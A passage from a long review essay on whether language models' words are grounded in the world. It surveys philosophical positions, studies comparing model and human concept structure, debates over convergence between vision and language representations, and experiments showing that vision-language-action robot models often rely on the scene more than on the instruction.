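The example is convincing for Sita, but a language model may have some of what fixed her meaning. The numbers a model computes for "bat" depend on the surrounding text. If they lead it to write that the bat flapped its wings, then some state in the model has distinguished the animal from the sports equipment and guided what it wrote. Training has also pushed the model to use "Napoleon" as people do, rather than as a name for an aardvark. These states do some of what an intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain what else an intention needs and why "bat" can't have a meaning without it.

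A different weakness of the externalist argument is that it makes reference very easy to achieve. A parrot that repeats "Peano" has also picked up a word with the right history. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that history can connect a model's words to things but thinks this leaves out how the model uses those words, for example when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls the reference that models may have "derivative" because all of it comes from what people have done and written.

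### Training that rewards the truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière think "grounding" has had five different meanings. A word can connect to the world (referential grounding), to sensations and movements (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to what a conversation partner understands (communicative), or to a store of facts (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. They classify Harnad's own proposal as sensorimotor, and say that linking a word to an image inside the system doesn't explain what makes the image represent anything.

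On one account, referential grounding has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have acquired or kept that state because it carries that information. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they do. If such a cell responds when there is no edge, the response is an error. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it wasn't selected for doing so, so smoke without fire doesn't count as an error.

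A text-only model can meet the information condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text deal with the world. Most people also rely on others for their connection to enriched uranium when they talk about it, since they have never been near any. The selection condition is harder to meet, because training on text selects whatever helps to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, a second program learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that this program predicts will rank highly. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive because they carry information about the world. In a later post, they add more tentatively that prediction may be enough in narrow domains. Models trained only to predict legal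 moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the positions on the board and affect which moves they predict.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training on the rankings selects states that carry information about what people believe rather than about the world. If all the raters wrongly believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, training will reward the model for agreeing with them. This objection is strong for questions where the raters have only their opinions, but weaker where something else decides the reward. For example, developers also train models on programming problems, where the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests. This is close to the partial grounding that Bender and Koller said unit tests could provide, though it only helps with words about code.

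### Adding pictures and ratings

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to weaken the intuition that pictures would help a model more than ratings. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A network trained to predict millions of these recordings would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But it would have no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has, because it would learn from records of other people's lives. The head-camera models are a small, real version of this network. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though recordings do carry more information about the world than text.

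Floridi and colleagues also think that adding pictures doesn't help, but for a different reason. They think that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by working on text that its writers had already grounded. In their view, photographs and the outputs of search engines and databases are also material that people have made, so adding more of them never produces a connection that was missing from the start. They think ratings don't help either, because a model that receives a low rating changes its numbers but can't treat the rating as a reason or answer for what it wrote.

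Each argument therefore gives its own verdict on present-day models:

| Position | Do images help? | Do people's ratings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Yes, if they come with text about them | Yes, as far as they reveal what people meant |
| Harnad | Not without the ability to act on things | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Not required | Not required |
| Externalists | Not required | Not required |
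| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Only if they lead to intentions | Only if they lead to intentions |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Only with the right kind of selection | Yes, if they reward truth |
| Floridi and colleagues | No | No |

Some of the table's entries are inferences. Piantadosi and Hill, for instance, were writing about models in general, not about ratings. But the table shows that the original form of Bender and Koller's argument, which began the recent debate, no longer applies to the leading models. Bender and Koller say that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs.

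It is harder to see what could count against Floridi and colleagues. They discuss experiments by Wu and colleagues, who found that models trained on scenes and words learned to use the scene to predict the matching word, beyond what could be explained by how often the words occur together. Wu's team also found the parts of the network responsible, and disabling some of those parts made the models perform worse. Floridi and colleagues call this a more complex way of avoiding the problem, because the scene reaches the model as data. They object to robots for the same reason, but that objection would apply to any input to any machine.

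### What would remain if everyone agreed on the facts?

Harnad and the externalists could agree on everything a text-only model does when it writes "Peano", and on where the word came from, and still disagree about whether the word means anything, because they are asking different questions. Harnad asks what the word means to the model, while the externalists ask whom it refers to, and the answer can be "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Much of Harnad's dispute with Coelho Mollo and Millière is about terminology. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming models understand anything. Harnad replies that he doesn't know what they mean by "intrinsic meaning" and thinks they are discussing something other than symbol grounding as he meant it.

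Researchers also disagree about whether a model has a real connection to the world if it inherits that connection from human writing. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's internal states may track the world this way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on human writing sets models apart from people. They describe nearly the same situation but disagree about whether to call it grounding.

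Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could help with them. One is how many readings a large body of text leaves open, which separates a library from the six-word dictionary. Another is whether the model's internal state determines which sense of "bat" it is using before it writes the next sentence. A third is whether training on ratings selects for truth or for agreement. Researchers could find questions that most raters get wrong and check whether the model internally distinguishes the true answer from the popular one.

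Learning from text alone also has a limit that doesn't depend on how we define meaning. Bender and Koller point out that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. A model can learn from books that lemons are sour and usually yellow, but to learn that the lemon on a particular table has gone mouldy, it needs a camera or someone to tell it.

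## Do the concepts machines learn match human concepts?

Researchers can compare a machine's concepts with people's without deciding whether the machine's words mean anything. Agreement on which fruit to call a lemon is weak evidence of a shared concept, so most studies measure how similarly the concepts are structured. Their results seem to conflict. In 2025, one team reported that language models fail to capture the bodily side of human concepts, while another reported that human-like concepts emerge from predicting text.

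### Lemon, vinegar and honey

The standard method is representational similarity analysis. The researcher lists the distance between every pair of items in each system and then correlates the two lists. A person's distances usually come from judgments of how alike things are, and a model's come from its internal representations or its answers. Suppose a person and a model give these distances between the tastes of three foods:

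| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and vinegar | 2 | 2 |
| Lemon and honey | 8 | 9 |
| Vinegar and honey | 9 | 8 |

The machine and human concepts have a correlation of 0.97 but differ on whether lemon or vinegar is closer to honey. This difference barely lowers the correlation, which comes mostly from the large gap between honey and the two sour foods.

The method also assumes that the model's lemon corresponds to the person's lemon. Unsupervised alignment drops this assumption. A program receives both sets of distances without the names and looks for the pairing of items that makes the distances fit best. Pairing each food with itself leaves two distances off by one point. All the distances match if the program pairs the person's lemon with the model's vinegar and the person's vinegar with the model's lemon, so it picks that pairing and gets only honey right.

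For larger sets, researchers often use a version called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the pairing that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the person's distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $D'_{kl}$ is the model's distance between items $k$ and $l$. $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the program pairs the person's item $i$ with the model's item $k$. A mismatch between two distances adds to the total only if the program pairs $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$. There are too many possible pairings to check, so the program starts from many random ones and improves each. Researchers use the items' names only at the end, to count how many items the program paired correctly.

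Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied both methods to 93 colours. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different pairs of colours look. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, with each colour given as the six-character code web designers use. The researchers also tried two simple formulas for the distance between colours. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB is meant to approximate how different colours look to people.

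| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours. The LAB formula correlates with people almost as well as GPT-4 does, but it matches hardly any colours. GPT-4 received only codes, which state the amounts of red, green and blue. The RGB formula uses the same amounts and fails, so GPT-4 must have drawn on something more, presumably what people have written about colours.

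The last row shows how strict the test is. Two groups of people fail it, although a colour-blind person can usually follow a conversation about ripe strawberries. Two speakers who fail the test may therefore still be able to share a word.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Passing the test doesn't show that two systems refer to the same thing, either. Quine used his "gavagai" example to argue that even all the possible evidence doesn't settle what a word refers to. A linguist could translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" or as "attached part of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of one, and the linguist can adjust the translation of other words, such as "same" and "one", until either version fits everything the speakers say and do.

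The same argument applies to distances. If we replaced everything a system represents with counterparts that stand in the same relations, no distance would change. The tiny dictionaries of fire and slush had this problem. A richer structure allows fewer such replacements, which is why a program can match 93 colours without their names. But the match only shows which item in one system goes with which item in the other, not what either item is about. Representational similarity analysis can't show this either, because the researcher supplies the pairing at the start.

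Matching people's colour distances also doesn't show that a system experiences colour. The LAB formula produces distances between colours, and nobody supposes that the formula experiences red. Even a perfect match with people's distances would not change that.

### Rating flowers for smell and torso movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how people and models rated about 4,442 words. They used Lynott's ratings for six senses and five parts of the body, and an older set from 829 people on seven other scales, including pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy a thing is to imagine. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all from 2023, followed the same instructions.

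For each scale, the researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven scales that don't mention the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

The models behind these totals differed greatly. GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement, and it also succeeded on all seven of the other scales. For vision, touch and the hands, GPT-4 agreed with individuals slightly better than they agreed with each other. It doesn't need to know more about touch than people do to achieve this, because one person's ratings contain quirks and mistakes, and a model that gives roughly average answers can come closer to most people than another person would.

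Qihui Xu's team also ran a representational similarity analysis on each group of scales. For OpenAI's models, the structure based on the senses was only slightly less human-like than the structure based on the other scales, but the structure based on movement was much less human-like. Google's models did much worse on both. The researchers suggest that people may rarely describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

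They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on scales related to vision, and suggest that training on images was the reason. This is hard to establish because the two models differ in many other ways. More kinds of input don't automatically make a model's ratings more like people's. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can also process sound and video and is probably of similar size. GPT-4o's ratings for hearing were no closer to people's (a correlation of 0.69, against 0.71 for GPT-4), and its ratings for vision were much further away (0.44 against 0.69).

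A model can also improve greatly without new input from the senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Minghua Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings. On an evaluation set of 1,572 English words, the similarity between its structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the structure based on movement improved too, from 0.11 to 0.35. When the researchers turned the training material into questions and answers instead, the model's ratings barely improved.

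The model received only words and numbers in this training. A high correlation on a rating test therefore shows that a model has certain information about bodies, but not how it got that information. The tests can also be unstable. Wu's team found that before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08, while Lee's team had found 0.33 for the same model with a different list of words.

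### What comes to mind for "justice"

A rating task specifies what a model should consider. *The Grounding Gap*, a May 2026 study by Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, mainly tests what models produce when the prompt doesn't mention bodies or feelings. The researchers gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns.

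Another AI model then sorted the answers into four kinds. For "adventure", someone might say "mountains" (senses and movement), "excitement" (inner states), "friends" (social life) or "risk" (a verbal association). The researchers calculated the share of each kind among the answers to each noun, and correlated these shares with those from people's answers across all the nouns.

The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled people's, and they included too many verbal associations and too few feelings.

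Using AI to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the correlations changed by only 0.014 on average. Translation may explain a little of the gap in the first experiment, because the original nouns were German and the models received them in English.

The human figure of 0.97 should be compared with the models' scores cautiously. It compares one group's pooled answers with another group's, while each model's score pools ten runs of a single model. One person who answered ten times would probably also score below 0.97, because other people have had different experiences. The comparison therefore partly tests whether one model can represent a group of people. But this can't explain the shortage of feelings, which appeared in model after model.

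The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between groups of people, and here larger models did better. In two of Google's smaller Gemma models, the researchers also found patterns of internal activity, called features, that tracked most of these scales. Strengthening a feature linked to social life made social answers more common.

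The models have much of the relevant information but don't bring it up as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to training on text prediction, and doubt that more of the same training will help. Another possible cause is that developers train chat models to give tidy, informative answers, and "fairness" may seem a better answer to "justice" than "the time my brother got the bigger room". Comparing the same models before and after chat training could help separate the two explanations.

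### Concepts from descriptions

The most favourable evidence comes from looking inside a model trained only to predict text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. They showed it example descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the word. With 24 examples, it produced exactly the right word 89% of the time.

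The researchers recorded the model's internal representation just before it produced each word, which avoided the ambiguity of single words such as "bat". They then tested whether distances between these representations predicted human judgments about the same things.

In one test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's distances between the objects predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the best possible score is about 68%. The model therefore got a little over half of the way from guessing to the best possible score. An older method based on which words occur near each other got about 30% of the way. LLaMA's representations did better on broad categories, such as animals or food, placing 91% of objects in the category people had chosen. They also predicted ratings on features such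 as how fast various animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82.

Ningyu Xu's team also used the model's representations to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The representations helped predict activity in many visual areas, and added most to the predictions in higher-level areas, which respond to categories such as faces and places. In areas that process simple visual features, representations based on people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity than the model's did. The behavioural results had a similar gap, with the model's structure differing from people's most in colour, followed by texture and shape. The researchers see a parallel with people born blind.

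Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked models to make the odd-one-out choices themselves. They collected millions of choices for 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also accepted images, and used them to place each object on 66 dimensions. People could make sense of many of the dimensions, objects of the same kind clustered together, and the results corresponded to activity in several visual areas of the brain. Like the model's answers in a rating test, these choices show what a model can work out when asked to compare things.

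Unsupervised alignment suggests that such similarity is more limited. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used it to match human judgments of the 1,854 objects to the internal representations of vision networks. The best networks, trained like CLIP on images with captions, matched about 20% of objects, compared with about one in 1,854 by guessing. Networks trained on unlabelled images matched individual objects no better than guessing, but they did better than guessing at matching an object to the right category, such as tools or vehicles.

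Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps sharpen object concepts. This is plausible, since people have different words for things that look alike. But the networks also differed in their designs and training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Even for the best networks, four in five objects were matched incorrectly.

### Are vision and language models converging?

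In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as neural networks improve, they will converge on the same internal representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If they are right, the shared structure probably comes from the world itself, and people might share it too.

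Huh and colleagues compared how vision models represent images with how language model represent their captions, using 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the ten images the vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions the language model placed nearest to the caption. They then calculated the share of pairs that appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

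Some of the apparent convergence is an artifact of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that several common measures give larger models higher scores even when the two models being compared have nothing in common. Larger models describe each input with more numbers, which inflates some measures of overall structure. They also have more layers, or stages of processing, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

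To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which image, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The new zero is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If a model scores 0.40 and that level is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

After this correction, a common measure of overall structure no longer rose steadily with the language model's ability, and the correlation between them fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The researchers instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, supports the claim about distances. It measured agreement on distances within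 a set tolerance, and agreement fell more than sixfold when the tolerance became ten times stricter. Under the strictest settings, larger models no longer showed a robust advantage.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the models agree very much even about neighbours. Suppose one of the 1,024 images shows a parked sports car. There may be only a dozen other vehicles in the set, so both models will list mostly the same ones. In a set of millions, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make. The two lists then no longer overlap, although both are sensible.

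When researchers compared the ten items nearest to a given item in one vision model and one language model, the overlap was 0.135 with a set of 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 or more in the larger sets, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language held steady. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the original test had measured agreement about broad groups.

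Koepke and colleagues used AI-written captions of up to 500 words to test whether missing detail in captions limits the agreement between vision and language models. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

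Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this to the brief and messy Wikipedia captions. With careful human descriptions, language models with more knowledge again overlapped more with a vision model, at a correlation of 0.66. This held even when an AI model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result supports the trend only for broad groups.

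### One hundred and eight instructions

All these models learn by watching or reading. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (January 2026), Milano and Nolfi asked whether a system that learns to act organises words in the same way. They trained a simulated agent to move around a small grid and obey instructions such as "pick up the blue key". Combining six verb phrases, six colours and three kinds of object gave 108 instructions. The agent learned by imitating a program that could already carry them out. The part of its network that processed the instructions had no previous language training, so the agent's representations of them came entirely from learning to act.

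The researchers then gave the same 108 instructions to language models and to models trained on images with captions, and compared each instruction's nearest neighbours in these models with its neighbours in the agent. For the four models that agreed best with the agent, the 15 nearest neighbours overlapped by 0.66 to 0.70, compared with about 0.13 for random representations. Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action converge on partly shared structures, and say it challenges the view that grounded knowledge requires direct experience.

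But the single nearest neighbour was the same only 4% to 7% of the time. A rough calculation shows that systems agreeing only on the verb phrase in each instruction could have produced these results. Suppose the agent and a language model both put all 18 "pick up" instructions together, did the same for the other verb phrases, and otherwise arranged the instructions at random. Each instruction would have 17 others in its group, so the two systems would pick the same nearest neighbour one time in 17, or 6%, and their lists of 15 would overlap by 15/17, or 0.88. Apart from chance variation, the measured overlaps are no higher than this.

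The systems may still have shared more than the verb phrase. They might have partly agreed about colours, for example. But we can't learn much about how similar their concepts are from simple instructions with so many words in common. Milano and Nolfi mention the small vocabulary and simple world as limits, and say their measures don't show that the systems ground words in the same way.

### Which people should a model match?

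The findings of Ningyu Xu's team and Qihui Xu's team fit together fairly well, although their conclusions sound opposed. Ningyu Xu's team studied mostly objects and found the largest gaps in colour, texture and shape. Qihui Xu's team asked directly about the senses and movement, where models are weakest, and found that models do well on scales such as pleasantness. The two conclusions might have been reversed if Ningyu Xu's team had tested only textures and Qihui Xu's team only pleasantness.

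The choice of items also matters. Three objects picked at random from 1,854 will often be something like a cat, a pear and a hammer, and broad categories will help a great deal in predicting which one people choose as the odd one out. A cat, a fox and an otter would be a harder test because the choice depends on finer differences. A model could score well on the first kind of question and badly on the second, so reporting the scores separately would make results much easier to compare.

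Human concepts also vary, so a model has no single set to match. Blind and sighted people group animals by colour differently, but we wouldn't normally conclude from this that blind people lack the concept of a flamingo. Similarly, if a language model organises concepts differently from sighted people mainly in terms of colour, we wouldn't normally conclude from that difference alone that it lacks those concepts.

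Language models may not resemble blind people in their concepts of movement, since blind people have kicked and thrown things and a language model hasn't. The poor results for movement among the models of 2023 fit this difference. But GPT-4 matched individual people on two of the five body parts, and extra training on ratings improved a smaller model's scores for movement without giving it a body. A test that required the model to do something with the word would be harder to pass by learning from other people's ratings.

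## Do robots that follow instructions understand the words?

A robot asked to put the ketchup in the basket has to do more with the word "ketchup" than rate it as people do. Many robots that take everyday instructions run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Other robots follow commands from a general language model. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT Astra directed a humanoid as it tidied a kitchen it had not trained in. Success rates on standard tests can be very high. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and each model succeeded in at least 92% of attempts in every group of tasks.

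Success rates like these don't show how much the robot relied on the words. If a table holds only a ketchup bottle and a basket, a robot that has often packed baskets may put the bottle in the basket whatever anyone tells it.

### From an instruction to a movement

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two leading models, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. Each combines a vision-language model, already trained on large numbers of images and texts, with a network called the action expert. The vision-language model turns the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers, which the action expert uses to produce a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.

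The action expert learns from recordings of robots carrying out tasks, often with a person at the controls. During training, a program mixes a recorded movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The fraction $t$ lies between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the lists from the vision-language model, and must predict $x_1-x_0$, the change that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. Suppose the robot's hand moved 5 cm to the left and the noise is 1 cm. If $t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 cm, and the correct answer is 5 − 1 = 4 cm. A working robot has no recording, so the expert starts from noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it reaches a complete movement. The same noise should lead to a movement to the left or right, depending on where the object named in the instruction is.

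Neither model has a separate part for connecting words to things, so any link between "ketchup" and the red bottle has to come from the vision-language model's earlier training or from the robot recordings. Training on the recordings can also damage what the model already knew. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematics problem to a model they had trained to control robots, and its answer broke down into repetitive gibberish.

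### Robots that never received an instruction

People usually record robot data by performing one task over and over in one place. A cabinet in view then nearly always means "open the cabinet". A network can learn which movement goes with which picture, and nothing in its training penalises it for ignoring the words. Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

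Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ the camera image. $H(\ell\mid v)$ is how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known, and $I(\ell;a\mid v)$ is how much the action adds to what the scene reveals about the instruction. If every scene goes with only one instruction, $H(\ell\mid v)$ is zero, so $I(\ell;a\mid v)$ must be zero too. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because none would show a different instruction leading to a different movement in the same scene.

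In January 2026, researchers tested how well a robot could perform without language. They trained one model normally and another with the instructions removed, then compared them on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. They did the same with the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, another benchmark.

| Tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
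| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal tasks are the exception because all ten take place in the same scene. A robot that picked a task at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed about 10% of the time.

This comparison shows that a robot could pass most of these tests without any words. The normally trained model may still have used its instructions, and on the Goal tasks it clearly did. In a simulator that looked unlike its training scenes, it also succeeded 55% of the time, while the model without instructions almost never did.

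### Asking for something else in the same scene

A more direct test is to keep the scene the same and change the request. Jiang and colleagues did this in October with LIBERO's Object tasks, where each scene contains six objects but the training instructions named only one of them. When asked for one of the other five, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the newly named object in 13% of attempts and for the old one in 86.5%. GR00T and two models that also learn to predict video went for the new object less than 2% of the time. On real robots, the rates were 10.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 4.2% for GR00T.

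The instructions did affect the models. When an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at the original Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. But when the researchers replaced only the object names with random nouns, success fell only to 96.6%. A sentence in the usual form seems to have triggered the usual movement, almost regardless of which object it named. The iCub that was told to use one tool but made the movement suited to another had a similar fault.

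These models could do well in training without learning the difference between "ketchup" and "milk", because the scenes already indicated the task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models on tasks that depend more on the instruction. The September benchmark has 75 training tasks but only six starting arrangements of objects, so most scenes allow 16 tasks. The uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, measured much as in Lian's formula, is 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO it is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two.

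After training on these scenes, the researchers tested each model under the same conditions, with the objects moved, with new combinations of familiar words, and with both changes. They scored whether the robot went for the right object, place or action separately from whether it managed to grasp or place anything. The best model on average was $\pi_{0.5}$, with these scores for choosing correctly:

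| What the instruction depends on | As in training | Objects moved | New instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, such as "left of" | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Properties of objects, and verbs | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Routes and final orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| "First … then", "not" and "if" | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

The model did need the words, since it scored only 6% to 20% in the training arrangement when the instruction was empty. Its problem was therefore different from the one Jiang's team found. It had learned to tell the instructions apart, but it seems to have treated many of them as labels for particular movements.

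The results for spatial relations support this interpretation. Five other models scored between 71% and 98% in the training arrangement and zero after the objects had moved. Guessing would sometimes have been right, so these models were probably still going to the places they had learned. In the training data, "the one on the left" and "the one at that spot on the table" always picked out the same object. The label that Marocco's robot learned was ambiguous in the same way, because it could have meant "ball" or "rolling". An English speaker would know which meaning was intended, and a model trained on millions of captions might have picked it out too.

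Guo and colleagues doubled the number of recordings for each task and worded the training instructions in up to five ways. Both changes helped somewhat, but large gaps remained. They didn't try training with more varied arrangements, which would be the most obvious way to separate "left" from a fixed spot. They mention that Physical Intelligence reports better instruction following from a later model, $\pi_{0.7}$, trained on more diverse data. Their results therefore apply to models adapted to a narrow set of scenes, which is common practice, and don't rule out that broader training would fix the problem. In a small trial with a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ also did worse on new instructions, succeeding in 6 of 40 attempts compared with 20 of 40 for instructions it had trained on, though the new ones may have been harder.

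### Does the named object register inside the model?

A robot that picks up the wrong bottle may have lost the information about which one was requested, or it may have kept that information and failed to use it. To tell which, Jiang's team trained a linear probe, a simple detector, on the numbers that the models $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T compute for the words of the instruction. The probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly, even though the models usually picked up the old one.

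This is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "ketchup" in the instruction. The effect of training on robot data is more informative. Before that training, the main patterns in these numbers depended mostly on which object the instruction named, but afterwards they depended mostly on the scene. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the model's numbers for the new name still drew most heavily on the part of the image showing the tomato sauce.

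Jiang and colleagues also estimated that the instruction supplied about a quarter of what $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert drew on in LIBERO, and about a tenth with the real robot. They take this as a sign that the words contribute weakly, but a small share doesn't necessarily mean a small influence. They don't claim to have found what causes the failures.

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for causes more directly, in a study from the same month. They changed instructions in five ways:

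- They swapped a word for a synonym.
- They swapped a word for a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- They reversed a direction, so that "the left plate" became "the right plate".
- They named an object that wasn't in the scene.
- They deleted the instruction.

The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model once with the original instruction and once with the changed one, saving the numbers at every layer. Then they ran the changed version again, but restored one layer's numbers from the original run. If the predicted movement got closer to the recorded one, that layer was carrying information from the instruction that affects movement. Because this is slow, they used a faster approximation for most measurements and checked it against the exact method.

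In GR00T, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers, and deleting the instruction had the largest effect in the late ones. Naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. Someone who understood the words would react differently to "pot" being replaced with "violin" than to it being replaced with "saucepan". The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ looked broadly similar but are much less reliable, because the approximation's correlation with the exact method was only 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T. For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

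The study compared every prediction with a recording made for the original instruction. It can therefore show that the word "right" changed the predicted movement, but not that the robot would have gone to the plate on the right.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models on LIBERO's ten Goal tasks and then tested them on reworded versions of the same instructions. Success fell from 98% to 47% for VLA-Adapter, from 72% to 4% for the small model SmolVLA, and from 93% to 74% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Yet the movements often still resembled those for the right task. The researchers compared each movement that followed a reworded instruction with the movements the same model would have produced for the ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter and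 94% for $\pi_{0.5}$, compared with 10% by chance.

Yin and Zhang then gave VLA-Adapter a reworded request, but replaced the numbers entering the last stage of its action network with those from the original wording. In this smaller test, the success rate rose from 60% to 96%. The part of the model that produces movements evidently works well only when it receives almost the same numbers as in training.

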